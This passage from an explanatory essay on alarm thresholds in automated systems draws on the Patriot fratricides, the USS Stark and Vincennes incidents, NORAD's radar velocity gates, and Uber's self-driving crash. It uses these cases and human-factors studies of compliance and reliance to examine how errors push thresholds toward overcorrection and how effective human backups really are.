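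Riggs writes that Patriots were on "weapons free," which he explains as permission for a battalion to launch without approval from above, not as a standard of certainty. The Air Force rule changed who decided to launch by requiring approval, but it left the person giving approval to decide whether the evidence had to include positive identification.

Other proposals aimed mainly to improve the information used to identify aircraft. The British board's recommendations and later additions included checking every aircraft's IFF after takeoff, adding cockpit warnings for all kinds of IFF failure, and coordinating flight routes more closely with missile batteries. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, better links between air-defense systems, and safe return corridors. An aircraft flying along an agreed corridor at an agreed speed is probably friendly even if its transponder has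 failed. But an enemy who learned the route could exploit it, so corridors also carry some risk of missing a real threat.

The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control over each engagement. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators could probably contribute more to the decision without adding much time. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, hoped the Pentagon would solve the problem by modifying Patriot, without major changes that could slow future operations. He estimated that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war. They disagree largely about whether an extra check would take too long, which depends on the target. Operators may have had a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, but they may have only a few seconds with a ballistic missile.

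In the following years, the Army adopted a new software version, PDB-6, that addressed many of the problems from 2003. It also tested a larger battalion-level coordination center that would take over firing decisions from the two soldiers in a battery's control station. The Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, which depends on their ability to stay alert and doubt a machine that is usually right.

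Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, wrote in 2007 that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still far too frequent in the tests. Poor training of the test crews may explain part of this, so the results do not show how well the new software would work with expert crews. But ten years later he reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

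The firing restrictions therefore definitely moved the threshold, but the evidence that Patriot's information improved is much weaker. Public sources give no error rates from before and after the changes, and the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had no working data recorders that day. In 1991, Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. To show that the detector itself had improved, the Army would have to run the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks, including friendly aircraft, ballistic missiles and low-flying cruise missiles, and publish both error rates.

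## How one error moves the threshold toward the other

After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, commanders made it harder for them to fire. Conversely, a force that has just missed an attack can become quicker to shoot. The best-known example is two incidents involving American warships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark did not defend itself against an Iraqi jet, and 37 of its crew died. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The order of events fits the idea that the first error caused the second, but the inquiries only partly support it.

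### What the Stark's crew detected

During the Iran-Iraq War, Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack shipping, and American warships patrolled the same waters. On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet missiles at one of these warships, the Stark, apparently by mistake. The timeline below combines findings from the inquiry led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, released in censored form by the U.S. Navy (2018), with details from the *Stark Report*, an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km).

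| Local time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8:58 p.m. | Radar detects the Mirage 70 miles away | Operators begin to track it |
| 9:02 | Its predicted path passes within 4 miles, and its radar locks onto the ship for several seconds | None |
| 9:03 | The jet is 43 miles away | An operator asks to send a radio warning, and the duty officer answers, "No, wait" |
| 9:05 | The jet turns toward the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices |
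| 9:07 | The jet fires its first missile at 22.5 miles | A lookout reports the light as a surface contact. The duty officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 9:08 | The jet fires its second missile | The crew sends two radio warnings and arms the decoy launchers |
| 9:09 | A lookout reports an incoming missile, and both missiles hit | Fire-control radar locks onto the jet |

An American radar plane had detected the Mirage and reported it about an hour before the attack, but the crew classified it as an aircraft that would fly past. They never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

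Their low estimate of the danger had some basis. According to the Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. If the missions were all alike, 330 missions without an attack on an American warship would suggest a risk below about 1% per mission. Intelligence officers had also told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely, though they called an indiscriminate attack a significant danger.

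A risk of attack too low to justify firing can still justify a radio call. Suppose one approaching jet in a thousand would attack, and a missed attack is a million times as bad as a needless call (both figures are invented). Under the decision rule, the crew should call whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds about 0.001, which is almost always. The pilot's answer or silence would then give them more evidence.

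The destroyer USS Coontz had responded in this way three days earlier, when a Mirage came within 39 miles. Its crew requested identification, turned the ship so its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned toward the ship. The Stark's duty officer could have taken the same steps without deciding that the approaching Mirage was hostile, much as Uber's car could have slowed gently before its software had reliably classified the object in the next lane.

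It is disputed whether those steps would have saved the ship. Sharp concluded that the crew could have defended the ship without taking the first hit if they had used its combat system properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. In the same paper's *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, acknowledged "deficiencies in the watch" but blamed the ship's radars and electronics. The House Armed Services Committee, quoted in Time, said that nothing the ship did could have ruled out a hit, but that an earlier warning and a turn broadside to the jet could have made one less likely.

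### The silenced missile alarm

The Stark carried a receiver that identified radar signals from aircraft and missiles and could sound an alarm for an incoming missile. The U.S. Naval Institute article, the only source here for this claim, reports that the main operator had turned off the alarm's sound. He later explained that it went off too easily and distracted him from analyzing other signals. The U.S. Navy text does not mention a silenced alarm, but censors removed nearly all of the inquiry's opinions and some of its findings.

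If the account is right, the operator raised a threshold himself because of false alarms. He may have had a sensible reason, since an alarm that sounds for harmless signals leaves less attention for other signals. But he also lost the true alarms when he turned off the sound, as Tesla did when it switched off AEB.

The alarm might not have changed the outcome. The receiver also displayed warnings on a screen, and neither of its two operators saw one. Its library of missile signals may have been out of date. But Rear Admiral David Rogers, who led a separate investigation in Iraq, reported that a radar warning device on the ship had registered a detection about a minute before the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. A crewman needed about 45 seconds to arm the decoy launchers, so starting at that moment would have left about 15 seconds, and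 the decoys take only seconds to spread.

Brindel had taken a similar precaution with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can find and shoot at missiles by itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might fire at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Like Uber's action suppression, this made the ship depend on a person to deal with a real emergency. The technician assigned to the gun left the room at 8:50 p.m. and had not returned when the missiles hit. Even in automatic mode the gun might have failed, because the missiles came in near the edge of its arc of fire.

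### Orders after the Stark

The rules of engagement already allowed the crew to defend the ship. They directed commanders to take all possible measures to protect their units and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp judged the rules sufficient. The Stark's crew therefore applied a stricter threshold than their orders required. The Naval Institute article suggests that commanders' fear of an embarrassing incident, such as shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet, may have encouraged this restraint.

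Guidance to ships in the Gulf changed within days of the attack. *Frigate's weapons turned off* (1987), from the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that ships were told to defend themselves more aggressively if they believed an attack was imminent. Their formal level of readiness stayed the same, although President Reagan said it had risen. The U.S. Navy text confirms that officials modified the rules of engagement after the attack but does not give the new wording, so the size of the change is unknown.

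Disciplining the officers probably had a separate effect on other captains. The Navy relieved Brindel and two of his senior officers of their posts, and Brindel and the duty officer later resigned. Any captain then serving in the Gulf could see what happened to officers who missed a threat. An order to act only on an imminent threat leaves much to a captain's judgment, and a captain who has seen a colleague lose his career for waiting may well judge a threat imminent sooner.

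### What the Vincennes' crew reported

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired.

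Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first public account of what the crew had faced. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry then contradicted it. The last row of the table comes from the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

| | Crew's report or first official account | Inquiry or recorded data |
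|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Path | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Transponder | Mode II, on a code linked to Iranian F-14s | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use |

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, the radar worked properly, but people in the ship's control room misread or misreported what was on their screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Fogarty's explanation that stress from the surface fight may have played a major role, along with "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data."

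These findings weaken the idea that the attack on the Stark caused the shootdown by lowering the threshold. If a fighter had been diving toward the ship, the rules in force before that attack would probably have allowed Rogers to fire. A stricter threshold would have protected the airliner only if Rogers had been required to wait for better evidence than his crew was giving him. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have protected it under either set of rules.

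The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft, presumably under the same revised guidance, and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles. The lesson of the Stark was available to both crews, so it alone cannot explain why only one fired. The comparison is imperfect because the Vincennes crew was in a gunfight and had more to fear and more to do.

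There is also evidence that the attack on the Stark mattered. In his endorsement of Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Crowe wrote that readers should put the day's events in their local context, which he said included the Stark attack and Iranian mines. He was describing the atmosphere in the Gulf, which doesn't establish that revised orders caused the launch.

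The decision rule helps separate three ways the attack on the Stark could have influenced the crew. It could have raised their estimate of *p*, the chance that an approaching aircraft was hostile, which would have been reasonable up to a point. It could have raised the cost they assigned to a miss. Or it could have changed how they read the evidence, so that they saw a climbing aircraft as a diving one because they expected an attack. The third is a mistake because it counts the expectation twice, once as a higher *p* and again as a higher likelihood ratio. Fogarty's phrase "unconscious distortion" describes it well, but the fight with the patrol boats could have created the same expectation without the Stark.

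Time was also short. The missiles destroyed the airliner about nine miles from the ship, a distance it would have covered in 70 to 80 seconds. The Stark's critics had complained that its crew sent no warning until the Mirage was well within missile range. A captain who took that criticism seriously would have thought nine miles was very late to act.

### NORAD's velocity gates

In the NORAD case, officials said that a filter had changed and that this had probably affected what they detected. NORAD, the joint command that watches American and Canadian airspace, tracked a Chinese surveillance balloon across the United States in early 2023. A fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4, where its debris would not endanger anyone on the ground. Two days later, NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, disclosed that NORAD had not detected four earlier balloons when they approached or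 crossed the country (Erickson, 2023, *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing on the High-Altitude Surveillance Balloon Recovery Efforts*).

A velocity gate is a sensor filter that discards radar returns from objects moving below a set speed. Radar can measure speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency between the outgoing pulse and its echo:

> shift = 2 × speed toward the radar / wavelength

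On a radar with a 23 cm wavelength, an airliner approaching at 250 meters per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 2,200 hertz, and a balloon drifting toward the radar at 20 meters per second shifts it by about 170. A gate set between those values keeps the airliner but drops the balloon, along with a great deal of clutter. VanHerck told reporters, according to DefenseScoop, that radars set to show everything from zero speed up to about 100 would produce far more information. FlightGlobal reports that NORAD also filtered by size and altitude to stop wildlife and clouds from triggering alerts.

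The filter made sense for an organization mainly looking for bombers and missiles. It prevented many false alarms but missed the rare object that mattered, much like a car radar that ignores stationary objects.

After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted the gates so that slower objects would show up. Detections rose, and American fighters shot down three more objects: one off Alaska on February 10, one over northern Canada on February 11 and one over Lake Huron on February 12. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said that closer scrutiny and enhanced radar "may at least partly explain the increase," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Congressman Jeff Jackson also wrote that the decision to look more closely came after the balloon incident, in his notes from a briefing by VanHerck, published as *The latest info on the aerial objects we shot down*.

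The gate change was only part of the explanation, since people were also watching their screens more carefully that week. Changing a gate puts more objects on a screen, but people still decide whether to fire. The President ordered the shootdown off Alaska, for example, after NORAD had detected the object on radar the previous day and investigated it. If officials had kept the old standard for permission to fire, pilots could have inspected the new objects and left them alone. The threshold therefore moved for both detection and permission to fire, or at least officials fired more readily just as more objects were being detected.

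European Security & Defence's *Balloon incursions prompt NORAD to look at modernising* (2023) reports that officials considered the objects a danger to civil aviation because they flew lower than the Chinese balloon. Officials had not yet said exactly what the objects were when the article appeared. President Biden said on February 16 that intelligence agencies thought they were most likely balloons owned by private companies, hobbyists or researchers, and that nothing connected them to Chinese surveillance.

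The three shootdowns were therefore probably false alarms if the hazard was foreign surveillance, though they may have removed a real but small risk if it was a collision with an airliner. Balloons of this kind had presumably been drifting over North America for years while the old gates filtered them out, and airliners had kept flying, so it is hard to believe that three in three days each had to be shot down. But the old setting had also missed four surveillance balloons, so some adjustment was probably justified.

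### The Gettysburg and the Kuwait shootdowns

Two recent cases look like further examples, but the published findings do not establish that a change of threshold caused either one. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at ships in the area. The crew of the downed jet survived.

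The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the report as an account of rapid missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's own summary, which SeaWaves reproduces, first cites a lack of integrated training. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also finds many causes, some systemic. Most of these causes left the crew with poor information or led it to use information badly, which would have made mistakes more likely at any threshold. Frequent attacks on the ships a cruiser is guarding can also make its crew quick to fire, even without an earlier miss.

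Much less is public about the shootdown in Kuwait. On the morning of March 2, 2026, early in the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. According to the US Central Command press release *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), all six crew members ejected safely, and Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

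Central Command attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses," which suggests missiles fired from the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single fighter may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Officials had not confirmed this. In September 2026, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* reported that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That settles which side shot them down but not why, and neither government appears to have published an investigation report.

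Some commentators suspected automation. New Lines Magazine's *'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) linked the shootdowns to a dispute over fully automated weapons and presented a Patriot battery as the most likely source, while conceding that nobody had explained the cause. Its question about why three aircraft would all fail an IFF check is a good one, but it applies equally whether a pilot or a missile battery fired, so it is not evidence of a software failure.

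A miss had also come the day before, on March 1, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. An Army report that reached the press in December 2026 found that radar and other defenses had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded (Inquisitr, *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6*, 2026). No published finding links the strike to how readily Kuwaiti forces fired the next day. Both errors happened under heavy attack, when defenders have more real threats to miss and more reasons to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

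The same objection applies to the Gulf in the 1980s. A crowded war zone increases the number of difficult decisions, so it produces more errors of both kinds even if nobody changes the threshold. To show that one error led to the other, an investigator would need to show that crews began acting on weaker evidence than before, for example by finding a changed order, a changed setting, or records of similar tracks that they had previously let pass. NORAD changed a setting, and the attack on the Stark led to changed orders, although their wording is missing. No such evidence is public for Kuwait.

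### Why the latest error counts for so much

People tend to overcorrect because errors leave far more evidence than correct decisions do. After the attack on the Stark, investigators could examine the deaths of 37 sailors, a damaged ship and a minute-by-minute record. Nobody could count the Iraqi aircraft that American crews might have shot down by mistake during the 330 earlier missions if they had been quicker to fire, because those shootdowns never happened. Preventing such false alarms was the main benefit of the old caution.

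It can be just as hard to see when a precaution has worked. The Mirage that approached the Coontz never turned toward the ship. The pilot may have heard the warning and kept away, or he may never have intended to come closer. The incident looks the same in either case, so the crew could not show that their preparations had prevented anything.

It is also hard to estimate how often a rare error happens from a single occurrence. If a threshold causes one miss every ten years on average, someone who looks only at the year of the miss would estimate a rate of one a year. Officials who choose a new threshold that year will probably move it too far unless they also consider the years without a miss.

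A simple model, with invented numbers throughout, shows where such reactions lead. Suppose a system scores every object. Harmless objects score 0 on average and threats score 4, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One object in a thousand is a threat, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares the threshold that minimizes expected harm with the thresholds reached by two habits of adjustment, each applied in small steps until the threshold settles.

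| How officials set the threshold | Misses per million objects | False alarms per million objects | Total cost, counted in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the decision rule | 106 | 2,990 | 8,300 |
| They move it by the same amount after every error | 288 | 288 | 14,700 |
| They move it 50 times as far after a miss | 85 | 4,270 | 8,500 |

Officials who move the threshold by the same amount after every error end up with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, because the upward and downward steps cancel out only when those numbers are equal. Equal steps don't reflect how much harm each error does, and in this example they nearly triple the misses and raise the total harm by almost 80%. Officials who adjust the threshold in proportion to the harm do nearly as well as the decision rule. Learning from errors can therefore work without anyone knowing the base rate, as long as the adjustments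 are small and proportional to the harm.

Real reactions rarely meet either condition. After a disaster, officials tend to make one large change, and its size may depend on how much publicity the error received. A balloon that millions of people watched cross the country got a stronger response than four that nobody saw, although missing a balloon is a more serious failure of warning than detecting one. Large changes also keep the threshold swinging back and forth instead of settling.

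But a change can be right even if it produces more errors of the other kind. If the old threshold was too high, a better one will cause more false alarms, and the first of them will look like proof that officials went too far. The Stark's crew needed to warn approaching aircraft sooner, and that was still true after Flight 655 was shot down. Officials could have set different thresholds for different actions, requiring earlier radio calls and weapons preparation without changing the standard for firing.

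Correcting one error does not always lead to the opposite one. No missed attack followed the restrictions on Patriot in 2003, because no more ballistic missiles came. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, though it made other changes too. Such cases attract less attention than the Stark and the Vincennes because no second disaster followed. Looking only at famous pairs therefore makes one error seem to follow the other more regularly than it does.

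## The human as the backup for a cautious or eager machine

Designers often accept a threshold that is too high or too low because they expect a person to catch the resulting errors. Uber's software withheld hard braking and left emergencies to the operator. The person backing up a cautious machine like this has to notice a hazard that the machine is not acting on, often without any signal. Patriot's automatic mode fired unless a soldier stopped it. With an eager machine like this, the person gets a signal but has to recognize in time that it is wrong.

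Psychologists describe the two situations in terms of compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying, and one who looks away from the road because no warning has sounded is relying. An operator who relies too much on a cautious machine fails to catch its misses, and one who complies too much with an eager machine acts on its false alarms.

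Simple arithmetic makes a human backup look very effective. Suppose a machine misses one hazard in 20, an attentive person also misses one in 20, and their errors are independent. Together they miss one in 400. But if the person looks away a third of the time and catches nothing during those periods, the pair misses about one in 55. (These numbers are invented.)

### The operator in Tempe

The NTSB studied video from a camera facing Uber's operator. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before it struck Elaine Herzberg, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. According to streaming records, a television show was playing on her account for the whole trip. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the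 speed limit to travel more than 500 meters. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just as Herzberg entered the left through lane. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for her from 637 feet (194 meters) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

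That estimate looks cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the car's full stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time left before impact. But at the maximum braking police measured, the car stops from 44 mph in about 21 meters, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds without braking. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the operator could therefore have started braking about a second later than the NTSB assumed and still have stopped in time.

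Uber's action suppression was partly meant to give the operator time to take over, but it began only 1.2 seconds before impact. By the same arithmetic, she had to be braking at full force by about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. No driver can react in the remaining tenth of a second or so, so she could have prevented the collision by braking only if she had noticed the hazard before the software declared an emergency.

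She did respond to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the software signaled that it was disengaging. That was fast enough for a routine handover. If she had taken three seconds to respond to an alert at the start of action suppression, she would have taken control too late, although a collision alarm might have made her react faster.

The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, or paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research the agency reviewed shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the machine can make the person a less effective backup. In the invented example above, suppose engineers cut the machine's misses from one in 20 to one in 100, but the person relaxes and now misses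 half the hazards. The pair then misses one in 200, twice as many as before.

Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. It found this many even though supervisors seldom checked the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Watching a show at work is still misconduct, and a conscientious operator would arguably have behaved differently. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction. But Uber could have used the video to measure how often its operators looked away, and investigators found no evidence that anyone at the company had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

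Uber had also removed the second operator. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat beside them and recorded events on a laptop. The second person could also spot a hazard or notice a colleague using a phone, though they were not a full-time lookout. Uber then put one person in each car, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for recording events. The driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use it.

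After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes should make operators more attentive, but they will still need time to react.

### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers this demand unrealistic. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is hard mental work. A person who has only been monitoring also needs time to understand the situation before intervening, and on Patriot that can take most of the minute.

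An alert crew can still believe a false symbol on the screen, so greater vigilance would not have been enough. In his 2007 report, Hawley describes an organization that taught soldiers to comply. Patriot's culture emphasized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Crews practiced fixed routines, and the Army judged them by how well they performed those routines. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

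In automatic mode, a crew can comply by doing nothing, so an operator who is confused or slow has the same effect as one who agrees. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He writes that officials could still claim to meet the requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

Hawley also faults the design process. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, but paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. He had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the Army's own board of inquiry also criticized the rote drills, and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

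He does not want crews to always distrust the system. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that checks every track may be overwhelmed. Crews have to learn when to trust the software, which takes longer than learning a routine.

### Experiments on false alarms and misses

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people who have experienced many false alarms respond late to a true one or ignore it. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance with alarms, because a person can reasonably doubt an aid's alarms and still trust its silence if the aid never misses anything.

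*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge moved outside its safe range, a failure the student had to report by pressing a key. One group had no aid, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

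| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the alarm's errors that students corrected | 65% | 95% |
| Average response time after a true alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Students' sensitivity to failures | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Sensitivity is a standard measure of how well someone tells failures from normal readings, regardless of where they set their threshold. Students with no alarm scored 3.03. They did clearly better than students whose alarm gave false alarms, but their lead over students whose alarm missed failures could have been due to chance.

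False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. Students whose alarm gave false alarms but never missed a failure did worse at the joystick task during silent periods than students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they were still checking the gauge when they didn't need to. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes in a related experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, and found that frequent false alarms drew attention toward the gauges and away from other tasks, though the experiment was too small to settle the question.

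Students corrected 95% of the misses but only 65% of the false alarms, which seems to favor cautious machines, but the conditions made misses unusually easy to catch. The gauge failed in every second trial, students knew which kind of error to expect, and they learned after each trial whether they had been right. They also had at least 18 seconds to notice a failure, whereas Uber's operator was waiting for a rare event that would leave her only a few seconds. The experiment lasted well under an hour, too short to show how attention declines over months of uneventful work.

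### Drivers who switch off automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts without the driver's agreement, unlike a warning, which the driver can ignore. A driver who distrusts AEB can override it or switch it off, and surveys suggest that many switch it off. According to CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows*, 34% of British drivers and 16% of Australian drivers said they turned off AEB. El Balad's Arabic article *واحد من كل 5 سائقين يعطل أنظمة أمان مصممة لإنقاذ حياته* gives a figure of 21.3%, from a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 drivers for a British car dealer, and reports that sudden interventions annoyed drivers.

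False alarms are a common complaint. The Swedish article *För mycket "pling och plong" i nya bilar* (Dagens PS) describes a survey of 4,553 German drivers in which more than eight in ten were satisfied with driver assistance overall. Among those dissatisfied with automatic emergency braking, 51% said it had braked for no apparent reason.

Survey estimates of how many drivers switch systems off differ. WhichCar reports that 20% of Australian drivers in a 2025 survey had disabled at least some assistance features, while *New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) gives 60% for a survey by an Australian insurer. The results probably depend on how the question is worded and which features it covers. For example, someone who once switched off a lane warning may be counted as having disabled safety systems.

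In 2023, researchers inspected more than 2,000 cars at dealerships around Washington, D.C., choosing models that keep the driver's last setting after a restart, and found AEB on in 93% of them. The sample covers one American region and cars that owners brought in for service, so the result doesn't contradict the British surveys. But it does suggest that far fewer drivers leave AEB off permanently than say they turn it off.

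Even a small number of drivers switching off AEB matters when designers choose a threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of emergencies that AEB responds to from 90% to 95%, but the extra false alarms lead one driver in ten to switch it off. Across all cars, the system then responds to only about 86% of emergencies, down from 90%. CarExpert quotes an engineer at Thatcham Research who told a consumer magazine that a car set to intervene sooner is "inherently more insurable, but also more annoying to drive." Such a car is more insurable only while drivers leave the system on.

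Making a system less irritating can lead more drivers to leave it on, even if its threshold stays the same. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, Aimee Cox, who led the inspection study, attributes its results partly to newer designs that are less annoying and slightly harder to turn off.

### Overriding a car and recalling a missile

The Tesla drivers in NHTSA's phantom-braking case could correct the car just by pressing the accelerator. They could see through the windshield that the road was clear, without relying on the car's cameras or software. But a driver who has learned to press the accelerator whenever the car brakes may also do so when the hazard is real.

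A Patriot crew has far less opportunity to correct a mistake. According to Hawley, an operator can abort a missile in flight. But an interceptor that averages one kilometer per second (an illustrative speed) reaches an aircraft 15 kilometers away in 15 seconds. In that time, someone has to realize that the target is friendly and order the abort.

The F/A-18 shootdown shows how hard it is for a crew to abort an engagement after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the battalion because it found that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew for certain they had fired at a jet. The system had reported a ballistic missile, and to abort, the crew needed a reason to doubt that report from some source other than the track itself.

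### When people do catch the errors

Attentive people do prevent errors, and false alarms don't always make them careless. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data on 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close, and 47% of the alerts were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and they often acted before the alert sounded.

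The study compared only five facilities, and a 47% false-alert rate is low compared with driving, where nearly all alarms may be false. But the controllers' habit of acting early probably explains much of the result. They were following the traffic themselves and did not depend on the alert to notice a conflict. Uber's operator also had a direct view of the hazard, but she had little to do except watch.

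Time is the first condition for a useful human check. The officers of the Patriot battery that held its fire on the second F/A-18 had time to examine the flight data, but a crew facing a real ballistic missile may not. A person with two seconds to approve or veto a decision will mostly follow the machine's recommendation.

The person also needs independent information. A driver can look through the windshield, but a soldier in a Patriot control station looks at a screen that displays the software's conclusions. A second person looking at the same screen adds little information, much less than a radio link to someone who knows where friendly aircraft are flying.

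People need practice with the machine's mistakes. These are too rare in operation to learn from, so training has to mix them with real threats to teach crews to tell the two apart. The Army has added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He also warns that simulators have trouble reproducing the extreme situations in which human judgment matters most.

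If any of these conditions is missing, designers should choose the threshold as though nobody will correct the machine. Under that rule, Uber would have counted a hazard as a miss if its software left it to the operator 1.2 seconds before impact.

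## Who sets the threshold and who bears the errors

A single person rarely decides how much evidence a machine needs before it acts. For cars, the manufacturer's engineers and managers decide first, and the government may later set a standard. In air defense, the weapon's maker, the army that trains the crews and the commander of the campaign each decide part of it. Most of these decisions are recorded in writing, but the people hurt by the errors can seldom read the records.

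### Uber's emails of November 2017

Uber did not need permission to introduce action suppression. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and have experts evaluate each application. Applications would include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from developers and to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. These self-assessments had been voluntary, and Uber released its own only after the crash.

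The written record of the decision therefore consisted of internal messages. Business Insider described some of them in 2018, citing seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit. They alleged that the unit's leaders feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut it down, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride planned for about April 2018. In November 2017, the product team sent engineers a document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride at a large demonstration.

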